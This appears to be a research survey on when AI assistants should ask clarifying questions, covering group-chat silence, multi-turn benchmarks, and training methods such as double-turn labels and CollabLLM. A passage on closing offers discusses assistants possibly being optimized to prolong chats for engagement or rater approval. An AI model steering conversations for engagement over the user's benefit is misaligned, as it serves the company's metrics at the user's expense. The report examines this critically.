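According to OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), the company taught ChatGPT to follow a group conversation and decide when to respond and when to stay quiet. Users could get a reply by mentioning ChatGPT by name, and it could also react to messages with emoji. OpenAI launched group chats on November 13, 2025, as a pilot in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan, and announced a worldwide expansion a week later. Up to 20 people could join a chat through a shared link.

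An emoji reaction is a useful addition to the four moves because, much like a backchannel, it shows that the assistant has registered a message without pushing the conversation off the screen. Unnecessary replies were distracting, and they also counted toward usage limits. Messages between people didn't count, but each ChatGPT response counted toward the limit of the person it was responding to, even if that person hadn't asked for it.

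On July 9, 2026, OpenAI stopped letting people create or join group chats. Existing groups in the UK became read-only, while people in groups elsewhere could keep sending messages for a time. OpenAI said in *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* that it made the change to simplify the product, and that it still wants ChatGPT to become more collaborative.

Any claim that group chats ended because ChatGPT spoke too much or too little would be a guess, since neither announcement includes figures on how often it replied or whether people welcomed its replies. A major developer did consider silence a behavior worth teaching, as the launch shows, but the product's closure is not evidence of how well the teaching worked.

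### Closing offers and commercial incentives

Assistants often finish a complete answer with an offer such as "Would you like me to turn this into a checklist?" The assistant doesn't need the reply to answer the original question, although the offer looks like a clarifying question. By suggesting the next step, the assistant takes some of the initiative from the user while appearing to ask permission. The offer can still be useful to someone who didn't know the assistant could make a checklist.

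One popular explanation for these offers is that companies want people to keep chatting. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that usage-based pricing and user-retention targets reward continued interaction, even when less of it would be better for the person. They think training adds to the problem, because a reward for pleasing the user in the next reply favors keeping the conversation going. They also point out that companies rarely learn whether a conversation later helped someone with a decision or a relationship, so such outcomes are hard to use in training.

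This argument is based on incentives, without measurements of what any company rewards. The incentives also don't all favor the same behavior. A company that charges developers by the token, as many do, earns more from long replies. A company that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the computing behind every extra message, but it also wants subscribers to stay. A company that wanted as many messages as possible might favor clarifying questions, since each one calls for another message from the user.

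The chat logs don't clearly support the engagement explanation either. The most common excess in WildChat and Bing Chat was the overresponse, which often answers the user's next question before they ask it and so could shorten the conversation. Overresponses fit better with raters' preference for longer answers, although companies that charge by the token would also earn more from them.

It's even less clear why models end replies with offers. Findeis and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena voters slightly disliked replies that ended with a follow-up question, so votes like these probably didn't teach models the habit. It could have come from fine-tuning examples, written instructions, or a deliberate attempt to increase use, but the public evidence doesn't show which. A company could learn more by removing the offers for some users and checking whether those users still got what they came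 for. Counting how many people accept an offer wouldn't be enough, because people can say yes with almost no effort and may not read the result.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, OpenAI commits to not optimizing its models for revenue or for time on site that doesn't benefit the user. Outsiders can't easily check this, because a long conversation could mean that the assistant was helping someone through a difficult problem or that it kept finding reasons to continue.

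## How current models handle incomplete requests in simulated conversations

Chat logs rarely show what a user wanted. In a simulated conversation, researchers choose the user's goal, so they can score the result and repeat the same request under different conditions.

### One request spread over five messages

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do worse when the same information arrives over several messages instead of one. They took complete instructions from existing benchmarks, had GPT-4o propose how to split each one into pieces, and then checked and edited the pieces by hand. The first piece gives the overall goal, and each later piece adds a detail.

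One instruction is a math problem. Jay is preparing for a snowball fight with his sister. He can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the assistant must work out how long he needs to reach 60. He loses 8 an hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. The table shows what an assistant can work out as each part of the problem arrives.

| Message | What the user reveals | What the assistant can work out |
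|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wants to know when Jay will be ready for the snowball fight | Nothing yet |
| 2 | The fight is with his sister | Nothing yet |
| 3 | He makes 20 snowballs an hour | His speed, but not his target |
| 4 | He wants 60 | 3 hours, if no snowballs are lost |
| 5 | 2 melt every 15 minutes | 5 hours |

An assistant that answers "3 hours" after the fourth message has made an assumption that it must drop after the fifth.

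The user simulator, GPT-4o-mini, sees all the pieces and the conversation so far. On each turn it reveals at most one piece, choosing one that fits the conversation. If the assistant asks how many snowballs Jay needs, for example, the simulator can supply that number next. Nobody tells the assistant that more details are coming. The conversation ends when the assistant gives a correct answer or the pieces run out, and the assistant gets credit for its best attempt.

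### How much performance fell

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, including o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on about 600 instructions from six tasks. They ran every instruction ten times in each condition, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the test, had these average scores out of 100:

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
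|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School math | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Every model did worse on every task when it received the instructions one piece at a time, and the average drop was 39 percent. Rewording the instructions explains little of this drop, because models that received all the pieces in one message kept 95.1 percent of their original performance. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

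A lower average can mean that a model has become less capable or less consistent. To separate the two, the researchers compared scores across the ten runs of each instruction. They call the 90th-percentile score a model's aptitude, and the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores its unreliability. Suppose two models each succeed in 60 percent of runs. One always solves the same six instructions out of ten and never solves the other four, so its average aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. The other solves every instruction in six of its ten runs, so its average aptitude and unreliability are both 100.

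When models received an instruction one piece at a time, their aptitude fell by an average of 16 percent and their unreliability rose by 112 percent. Scores from good and bad runs on the same instruction differed by about 50 points. Aptitude is a generous measure, since a model that passes a pass-or-fail task in only two of ten runs gets the maximum score. Even so, the models could often find the right answer from scattered information, although they didn't do so consistently.

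### Early answers built on guesses

In the conference version of *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the drop to models answering too soon. A model fills in missing details, writes a complete solution, and then keeps parts of it after the user supplies different details. Correct Python programs were 27 percent longer when the request came one piece at a time, which suggests that they contained leftovers from earlier attempts.

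In the programming and math tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This difference probably overstates the harm of answering early. A conversation ends with the first correct answer, so a first attempt that succeeds always counts as late, even if it came after only two messages. In the other four tasks, models usually attempted an answer on the first turn, so early and late attempts could not be compared.

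A separate test gives better evidence that the earlier exchange hurts performance. When a conversation had revealed every piece of the request without producing a correct answer, the simulated user listed all the pieces again in one message and asked for another try. GPT-4o averaged 76.6 on four tasks with this extra chance, compared with 90.9 when it received the same list at the start of a new conversation. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users who are stuck to start a new chat with all their requirements in one message.

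The model's own replies may be only part of the problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, replayed 2,973 conversations with the same user messages but replaced the assistant's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged." Scores rose by only 0.027 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. That average may combine gains and losses, because deleting a reply can also remove useful work, such as a nearly finished program. Of 237 selected conversations that had gone badly, 63.7 percent contained at least one reply whose removal improved the result.

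Early guesses therefore cause some failures, but models probably also have trouble combining details from several messages. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) offers another explanation, that models misread what users mean. It argues that making models larger won't be enough to fix this, and uses a second model to rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions.

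### Two messages are enough

Few people split a request into five pieces, so Laban and colleagues divided each of 31 instructions into two to eight pieces, keeping the task the same. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both became much less reliable with only two pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 points with the complete instruction to 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight.

The researchers conclude that whether the user says everything at once matters much more than the number of pieces, although GPT-4o's figures suggest that the number matters somewhat. For this test, they chose instructions with exactly eight details, while most in the main experiment had three to five, so splitting a simpler request in two might not hurt performance.

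The kind of task also matters. Neither model's translation got noticeably worse when the user supplied a German document two sentences at a time. A model can add each new pair of sentences to the existing translation, whereas learning that snowballs melt changes the whole answer.

### Whether newer models still lose performance

Laban's team later repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (2026), the drop in accuracy shrank from 39 to 33 percent, and some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks. Li and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and found that the size of the drop depended on the model and the task. Models that did better with complete instructions did not always hold up better when details came gradually.

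*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports an average accuracy loss of 36.3 percentage points across eight models and four kinds of task. But two models, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4, kept at least 85 percent accuracy in every multi-turn programming test. The paper suggests that progress in coding assistants may explain this, since programmers often work through long exchanges. It also tested conversations in which the user considers changing the request. Accuracy fell by a further 5.55 points when the user made the change and 8.06 points when the user decided against it, so models had trouble keeping track of which version of the request still applied.

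The best recent models have reduced the drop in performance, especially in programming, but have not eliminated it. Frequent clarifying questions do not eliminate it either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested factual questions that require combining several clues. With document search, 40.7 percent of assistant turns were requests for clarification and 44.2 percent were attempts to answer, but performance still fell when the clues came one at a time.

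### The trade-off between wrong assumptions and needless questions

In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured what users had to put up with during a conversation, because a conversation can be irritating even when the final answer is correct. Each simulated user has a fixed set of preferences, just enough to settle what an ambiguous request means. For example, a user who asks "How many goals did Ronaldo score?" may mean Cristiano Ronaldo or the Brazilian Ronaldo Nazário, and the preference records which one.

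If the assistant asks about one of these preferences, the simulator states it. If the assistant asks about anything else, the simulator tells it to use its best judgment. If an answer conflicts with a preference, the simulator points out the conflict. The conversation continues until an answer fits the preferences or the assistant has had ten turns.

Dutta and colleagues count three signs of dissatisfaction:

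- A wrong assumption is a preference that the user has to correct because the assistant didn't ask about it.
- A repeated question asks about something that the assistant has already asked or the user has already settled.
- An irrelevant question concerns none of the user's preferences. It counts for less early on, when more is still unclear. If a request has two meanings and one preference would settle it, such a question counts as half a fault before the user has stated the preference and as a whole fault afterwards.

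The researchers ran a separate conversation for every meaning of each request, so an assistant couldn't do well just by choosing the most common meaning. With no instruction about ambiguity, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 usually answered immediately. The table shows how GPT-5.4 did on ambiguous factual questions with three prompts.

| Average per conversation, unless marked % | No instruction | Instruction to clarify | Tuned prompt |
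|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumptions | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Repeated questions | 0.12 | 1.83 | 0.15 |
| Irrelevant questions (weighted) | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Turns | 1.90 | 4.20 | 2.10 |
| Conversations with none of the three faults | 31.84% | 24.61% | 39.49% |
| Accuracy | 63.47% | 59.80% | 64.68% |

The instruction to clarify required GPT-5.4 to ask about every ambiguity and assume nothing. It removed about two-thirds of the wrong assumptions, but the conversations became more than twice as long and fewer of them were free of faults. Some of the extra questions merely asked the user to confirm a meaning the model had already understood. Others sought finer distinctions on a settled point. For example, the model kept asking what "why" meant after a user had explained that it referred to a capability and not a motive.

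### Telling a model when to ask

Dutta and colleagues created the tuned prompt with an automated process that found recurring mistakes in 600 conversations and turned them into eight rules. Half of the conversations had no instruction, and half had the instruction to clarify. Under the rules, for example, the model should ask about all real ambiguities in one message and accept each answer as final. It shouldn't ask when there is a clear convention, or silently choose the best-known meaning when a less common one is also plausible.

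These rules raised the share of fault-free conversations by 7.65 percentage points, well above the typical variation of about 2.8 points between runs. On database queries, the share rose from 36.0 to 44.8 percent, while the plain instruction to clarify cut it to 17.4 percent. The plain instruction did help with charts, where it raised the share from 19.9 to 29.6 percent, close to the tuned prompt's 32.0 percent. A chart request leaves less to ask about because the data table limits the choices.

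An order to ask questions produced too many of them, but a gentler instruction changed little. Laban and colleagues added a sentence telling GPT-4o that the user might leave out information and that it could ask for clarification if needed. Its average score on four tasks rose only from 59.1 to 60.2. GPT-5.4 did better with rules about which questions were worth asking, a judgment that the value of information is meant to quantify.

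Most conversations with the tuned prompt still contained at least one fault. Training can go further than a prompted instruction. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five models to hold back during the intermediate turns and to answer at the end as they would have answered the complete instruction. It reports that this largely closes the gap caused by incomplete requests, though it tested only about 100 instructions per task.

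Dutta and colleagues' design also favors asking questions, because every request in the test is ambiguous and the researchers state this in both prompts. The results therefore can't show whether the tuned prompt would make GPT-5.4 ask needless questions about complete requests. The scoring also penalizes replies that cover several meanings. The researchers treat each answer in such a reply as a separate assumption, even though a user might prefer two short answers to being asked a question.

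### How realistic the simulated users are

Laban and colleagues acknowledge that people don't reveal facts this way, and describe their experiment as a stress test, not a measurement of natural conversation. But they point out that they edited the pieces by hand to sound natural, that the simulator chooses pieces to fit the conversation, and that performance dropped even with two pieces. They also expect real conversations to go worse, because their simulated users never give up or misunderstand a term, and always provide every necessary detail in the end. They cite a study by Chang and colleagues in which people who had to convey a complete instruction through a chat included everything only 34 percent of the time.

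Other comparisons with real users suggest that simulated users make an assistant's job easier. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users disclose more and are more easily satisfied. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users asked questions in 18.8 percent of their turns, compared with 9.8 percent for real users, and were about twice as likely to use polite expressions such as "please." An assistant trained on simulated users may learn to rely on more help than real users give.

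Real users can be easier for models in one respect, though, because they repeat themselves. In the human conversations examined in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), people returned to 38.8 percent of the parts of their task, and a third of their messages only repeated earlier information. When Laban and colleagues had the simulated user restate all the earlier pieces on every turn, GPT-4o's average rose from 59.1 to 65.3. Ordinary repetition is less thorough but may still help, so the drop with real users could be smaller or larger than the simulated one.

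Dutta and colleagues restrict the simulator so that other researchers can reproduce the results, not to make it more realistic. When they replaced GPT-5 with the weaker Phi-4 in an unrestricted simulator, the same assistant's measured accuracy fell from 63.2 to 45.4 percent. With the restricted simulator, it stayed at about 62 percent.

The two experiments also differ in what the assistant must do to get the missing details. Laban's simulated user supplies another piece on every turn whatever the assistant writes, so an assistant could collect all the details by replying "Go on" each time. A real user may think the request is already complete and add nothing unless the assistant asks. Dutta's test is closer to this situation because the simulated user reveals a preference only after the assistant asks for it or gets it wrong. But that user recognizes every wrong answer, whereas a person who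 asks how many goals Ronaldo scored may not notice that the number belongs to the other Ronaldo.

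## Training that judges a question by the answer it leads to

Raters who see only the assistant's next message have to guess where a clarifying question would lead. Zhang, Knox and Choi propose that raters instead answer the question, read the assistant's response, and only then compare the question with a direct answer. They call the resulting judgments double-turn preferences because the assistant has taken two turns by then.

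### How double-turn labels work

In the experiments, simulated users take the raters' place. The training queries are real Google searches that up to five people had answered from Wikipedia. When those people gave different answers, the method treats each distinct answer as what one user wanted. It then produces the labels in five steps:

1. Every user sends the same query.
2. The assistant produces six candidate clarifying questions and one direct answer.
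3. For each question, a simulator writes the reply each user would give, based on the answer that user wants.
4. The assistant answers each user separately.
5. Each of the seven first responses is scored by the share of users who got the answer they wanted. If a question ties with the direct answer, the direct answer ranks higher.

The rankings supply ordinary preference pairs, and DPO does the rest.

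One test query is about when the queen became queen of England. Of three users, one means Victoria, one means Elizabeth II and one means Anne. A trained model asked which queen the user meant, then gave the expected date for Victoria and Elizabeth but not for Anne. The table shows the training score for that exchange and for two invented alternatives.

| First response | Victoria | Elizabeth II | Anne | Score |
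|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which queen do you mean?" | Right | Right | Wrong | 2/3 |
| "6 February 1952." | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1/3 |
| "Do you want the exact date?" | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1/3 |

The first question ranks highest. The second is useless because all three users say yes and get Elizabeth's date, so it scores the same as the direct answer but ranks below it.

The score is only as reliable as the answer key. For Anne, the model gave 8 March 1702, the day she became queen of England, but the answer key lists 1 May 1707, the day England and Scotland united.

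The scoring also favors asking in two ways. First, it gives every meaning equal weight, so a direct answer to a query with three meanings can't score above 1/3, even if nearly everyone who types it means Elizabeth. Second, the tie rule is the only penalty for asking, so a question wins if it helps one more user than a direct answer would, even if all the other users gain nothing by answering it.

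### Gains over single-turn labels

The researchers measured success with F1, which combines precision, the share of the system's answers that are right, with recall, the share of the expected answers that it gives:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In the example, asking "Which queen?" leads to three answers, two of them right, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67. An answer given after a question counts as right only if it goes to the user who wanted it. Giving only Elizabeth's date, without asking, has a precision of 1 but a recall of 1/3, so its F1 is 0.5.

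The test set comes from AmbigQA and has 1,960 questions. People marked 1,172 of them as ambiguous, and these have an average of 3.7 answers each. The table gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 100 for three base models.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, fine-tuning only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, single-turn labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
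| Always asks, double-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Asks or answers, double-turn labels | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Models trained on double-turn labels scored about 4 to 6 points higher than those trained on single-turn labels. Compared with fine-tuning, single-turn labels barely helped Gemma and slightly hurt Llama 3, which supports the suspicion that they don't reliably identify useful questions.

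The comparison changes both whether the training looks ahead and where its labels come from. The single-turn labels came from a general-purpose reward model, while the double-turn labels were based on the expected answers. Another version of the training also looked ahead and used the expected answers, but it ranked questions by how probable those answers became after the users' replies. It beat the single-turn labels with Llama 3 and Gemma but fell slightly behind them with Llama 2, at 27.2. Looking ahead therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement, and checking whether users got their answers worked better than checking probabilities.

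Asking also helped on questions with only one meaning, which shouldn't need clarifying. Gemma's F1 on these rose from 26.1 when it always answered to 40.7 when it always asked. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model recover correct answers in general. But some of their examples suggest that the simulated user, who knew the answer, may have helped by giving hints. When asked who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2014, the model asked which individual or organization had won it. The simulated user said "the individuals who won," and the model then named both winners instead of one. A real user wouldn't have known there were two. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but not replies that only hinted at it.

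### Whether to ask at all

The models with the highest F1 asked a question every time, which would be tiresome in practice. When the researchers let the models choose whether to ask, the models answered 38 to 44 percent of queries directly. Their F1 was well below that of the models that always asked, but 3 to 4 points above that of the models that never asked.

Zhang and colleagues report a 3 percent gain over existing methods in judging when a direct answer is enough. Their measure is whether the model answers directly when a question has one meaning and its direct answer would be right. On this measure, the Llama 2 version scored 61.9 percent, compared with 57.7 for a separate planner trained on human labels of ambiguity and 55.4 for choosing at random. But the planner was better at predicting those human labels, scoring 59.0 percent, compared with 53.7 for the Llama 2 version and 52.1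 for random choice. The planner also predicted the labels better with Gemma, though not with Llama 3.

These results are compatible because double-turn labels teach a model to ask when asking would improve its own answers, not to detect ambiguity. A model that knows nothing about Queen Anne gains little from learning that the user meant her. *CLEAT* (2026) bases a training method on this, comparing how well the same model does with and without the user's reply. It notes that the more informative of two questions may be no more useful than the other, even when both replies are reliable and asking carries no penalty. A weak model may therefore learn to guess at requests that a person would want clarified.

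### Learning from a few dozen conversations

Zhang and colleagues had more than 64,000 queries for preference training. *Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training, a method meant for developers who have only a few dozen conversations. The method starts from recorded conversations and treats the assistant's choice to ask or answer at each turn as correct.

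In one example, a user asks for the recorded investment for the Americas, but the company's table lists one figure for leases and another for loans. In the recorded conversation, the assistant asked which kind the user meant, so that question is the preferred response. A large language model then writes the rejected response, which answers "$3,419" without asking. When the request is clear, the recorded answer is preferred over a needless question.

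The model in training then writes its own response, which changes the pair:

- If it makes the wrong move, its response replaces the rejected one.
- If it makes the right move, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model gives an answer. When that answer is correct, the whole exchange becomes the preferred response. When it is wrong, the exchange becomes the rejected one.

A model can therefore lose even after asking at the right time, because it asked about the wrong thing or misused the reply.

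Chen and colleagues used Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, to compare this method with ordinary fine-tuning on PACIFIC, a collection of conversations about financial reports. One score measures how well the model chooses between asking and answering. It averages the F1 scores for the two choices, so a model can't do well by always answering. The other measures how closely the final answer matches the expected one when the model has asked a question.

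| Training conversations | Right move, fine-tuning | Right move, new method | Answer after asking, fine-tuning | Answer after asking, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 69.0 | 82.2 | 43.5 | 57.2 |
| 100 | 82.3 | 86.0 | 49.9 | 57.4 |
| 250 | 86.9 | 89.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 |

The method's advantage over fine-tuning is largest with the least data. On a database task, a model trained with the method on 250 conversations got 52.3 percent of queries right, only 1.3 points more than one fine-tuned on the same data. Fine-tuning on all 14,000 available conversations reached 63.1 percent, so a developer with plenty of good examples may not need the method.

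Chen and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. With 50 conversations and no simulated continuations, the score for the right move barely changed, at 81.4, but the score for answers after a question fell from 57.2 to 50.1. This follows from the design, in which the recorded conversation determines whether the model should ask, and the continuation affects only how well it asks and uses the reply. Double-turn labels instead use the outcome to decide whether asking was right.

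If the recorded assistants asked questions at bad moments, the model will learn to do the same. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the questions were well timed. In a second set of conversations, about reading passages, annotators had agreed poorly on which requests were ambiguous. When trained on 100 or 250 of these conversations, the new method was no better than fine-tuning at choosing when to ask, although its final answers were closer to the expected ones.

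### Using the user's reply

Learning when to ask may be easier than learning to reach the right answer afterwards. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on PACIFIC. Before training, both models answered almost every ambiguous request without asking for clarification. After training, they asked in 68 and 71 percent of those cases, respectively, but only 28 and 18 percent of the conversations in which they asked ended with the right answer.

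Su and Healey conclude that the models' main weakness is in answering correctly after the user has clarified, but their figures also include other kinds of failure. The simulated user replied "irrelevant" unless the model's question matched the expected one, so a poorly chosen question also led to a wrong answer. The models got only 38 and 36 percent of clear requests right, which suggests that they had trouble with financial tables even when nothing needed clarifying. Even so, a developer who measured only how often these models asked at the right time would greatly overestimate how much they helped.

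### Telling the model what a question costs

A model trained by either method learns one habit for all users. But someone who is driving may prefer a short question to a list of possibilities, while someone at a desk may prefer the list. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a model that reads the costs in its prompt and adjusts to them. It can guess one meaning, list answers for several meanings, or ask. Its reward is

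$$\text{accuracy} - \alpha \times \text{questions asked} - \beta \times \text{words in the final answer}$$

where accuracy runs from 0 to 100. Suppose a guess has an expected accuracy of 60, and listing both answers or asking first would raise it to 75. A single answer takes 2 words and the list takes 12.

| Costs | Guess | List both answers | Ask, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free questions, costly words (α = 0, β = 5) | 50 | 15 | **65** |
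| Costly questions, cheap words (α = 20, β = 0.1) | 59.8 | **73.8** | 54.8 |
| Both costly (α = 20, β = 5) | **50** | 15 | 45 |

The researchers had the model talk to a simulated user many times about each request, under nine combinations of penalties. For each combination, they found the sequence of moves with the highest average reward across all the request's meanings, and fine-tuned the model on the best conversations that followed that sequence. They used the average because the single best conversation could have resulted from a lucky guess. They repeated the process three times, each time with conversations from the newly trained model.

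On both AmbigQA and PACIFIC, the trained models, based on Gemma 2 9B, asked questions less often as the penalty for asking rose and listed fewer answers as the penalty per word rose. Their behavior also changed smoothly at penalty values they hadn't seen in training. The researchers trained a separate model for each dataset and tested it on the same kind of question, so the evidence for generalization is limited to new penalty values on familiar tasks.

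Just describing the penalties in a prompt didn't work. On AmbigQA, the untrained model asked more often when the penalty for asking was higher, and when it reasoned about the reward first, it ignored the penalties. Newer models may be better at this arithmetic.

Training also improved the overall reward. On ambiguous PACIFIC requests, the trained model averaged 54.3, compared with 45.5 for a model that always asked and 42.4 for one that always answered. It asked for clarification on about 43 percent of the ambiguous requests and 21 percent of the clear ones. On ambiguous AmbigQA questions, which it had to answer from memory, its accuracy still averaged only about 20 out of 100.

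Berant and colleagues leave it to later work to infer the costs from users' feedback. If that worked, an assistant could adjust how many questions it asks each user without being retrained.

### Beyond one question about one fact

Zhang et al. and Berant et al. allowed only one clarifying question per request. All three methods used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and short tasks with known correct answers. Work from the second half of 2026 relaxes some of these restrictions.

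Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, allow up to three questions and reward each one separately. The reward depends on how much the user's reply increases the probability that a fixed reference model gives to the right answer:

$$\log P(\text{right answer, with the reply}) - \log P(\text{right answer, without it})$$

A reply that raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.6 scores $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, before scaling. A separate bonus or penalty trains the model when to ask. On PACIFIC, the 7-billion-parameter model asked clarifying questions about 87 percent of ambiguous requests and 26 percent of clear ones. Only about 16 percent of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous, so roughly three in five of the requests it asked about were already clear.

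Training can also teach a model to stop asking questions too soon. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) uses tasks in which the assistant needs up to three questions to work out which object the user means. One trained model stopped after the right number of questions in 98 percent of cases. But in one reinforcement learning run with a different method, the model stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 training conversations. By the end of the run, it answered after a single question in 84 percent of the cases that needed two or three.

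In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) move from factual questions to real requests sent to a commercial assistant. They removed details from complete requests, so that "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" became "Help me work on this article." Their reward is based on how many details each question recovers and an estimate of how good the final answer will be. The table shows how often models asked before answering.

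| Model | Vague requests | Complete requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.8% | Not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.4% | Not reported |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, prompted to ask | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The prompt made Qwen ask more often about both kinds of request, but training taught it to tell them apart. It may have learned this partly from style, since a language model had rewritten the vague requests but not the complete ones. On AmbigQA, without further training, the trained model asked about 16.3 percent of the ambiguous questions. That was up from 1.1 percent and above GPT-5.4's 5.1 percent, but far below its rate on the requests it had been trained for.

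Even this test relies on known answers, because the researchers know which details they removed. Someone who wants help with a cover letter may not have decided what it should emphasize, so there is no hidden detail to uncover. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* acknowledges that preferences can emerge or change during a conversation, but under its fixed list of details, a question can't earn credit for helping the user form a preference.

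## Training that rewards the whole conversation

Most of the methods above judge a question by the answer that comes soon after it, which is harder to do for longer tasks. Someone who works on a cover letter with an assistant over eight exchanges can say at the end whether the letter is any good, but that verdict doesn't show which of the assistant's messages helped. In reinforcement learning this is called the credit assignment problem. Training has to divide a reward that arrives at the end among the turns that led to it.

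### Ways to divide the reward

The simplest solution gives every turn the same credit. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the scores. An attempt can be a whole conversation with a simulated user. If conversation $i$ gets the reward $r_i$, every message the assistant wrote in it gets the credit

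$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose four conversations about the same letter score 8, 6, 6 and 4. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so the credits are 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training then makes every message in the best conversation more likely, even if one of them was a pointless question about fonts. Such errors even out only over many conversations, as similar questions also appear in low-scoring ones and training makes them less likely.

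Developers can judge a single message more precisely by simulating several ways the conversation might continue after it and averaging the results. Double-turn labels do this for one exchange. The computation required grows quickly because every candidate message needs its own set of simulated conversations. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) avoids some of this computation by training a model to predict how well the conversation will go after each candidate message. Developers can use these predictions as the reward in ordinary single-turn training, without a simulated user.

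Raters can also compare two finished conversations, as Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) propose in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback*. Like Zhang, Knox and Choi, they think raters need to see where a question leads. In their method, the model holds two conversations from the same starting point, and a preference model estimates which one a rater would choose. Another model learns to predict at each turn how likely the conversation is to win such a comparison. Training rewards a message when it raises that prediction.

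Shani and colleagues tested the method on a model that plays a teacher. The simulated student prefers a certain way of learning, such as class discussion, but the teacher isn't told which. With a 770-million-parameter model, the new method's conversations won 72.3 percent of comparisons against those of a model trained on single-turn ratings. A simpler method, using an ordinary reward model trained on whole conversations, won 54.8 percent. Both margins were larger with a 3-billion-parameter model.

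The researchers also tried single-turn labels made by continuing the conversation from each of two replies and comparing the endings. These worked about as well as ordinary single-turn ratings. One explanation they offer is that such labels go out of date, because they are based on how the original model would have continued, and training changes that. Double-turn labels could have the same weakness. All the preferences in this experiment came from language models, so the results show only that the teacher learned to match language models' judgments of good teaching.

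### How CollabLLM scores a message

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score each message by simulating what comes next. For a message $m$, the reward is

$$\text{reward}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[R(h, m, f \mid g)\right]$$

where $h$ is the conversation so far, $f$ is a possible continuation and $g$ is the user's goal. The researchers estimate this average from three simulated continuations, each up to two exchanges long. They call the number of exchanges the window. The score for a whole conversation has three terms:

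$$R = \text{task success} - \min(\lambda \times \text{tokens},\, 1) + \text{interactivity}$$

Task success compares the result with a reference, for example by running tests on a program. The middle term penalizes the amount of text the user has to read and write. With the $\lambda$ used for code and math, the penalty reaches its maximum of 1 at 2,000 tokens, and further text doesn't increase it. A language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1.

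The table shows an invented coding request. Asking a question leads to working code in two of three continuations and averages 1,000 tokens. Writing the code at once leads to working code in one of three and averages 1,400 tokens.

| Message | Task success | Length penalty | Interactivity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a question | 0.67 | −0.50 | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| Write the code at once | 0.33 | −0.70 | 0.40 | 0.03 |

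The question scores much higher, but about half of its lead comes from interactivity. With these numbers, it would score higher even if it didn't improve the code. The instructions for rating interactivity give top marks to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions," so part of the reward is for asking itself rather than for the results.

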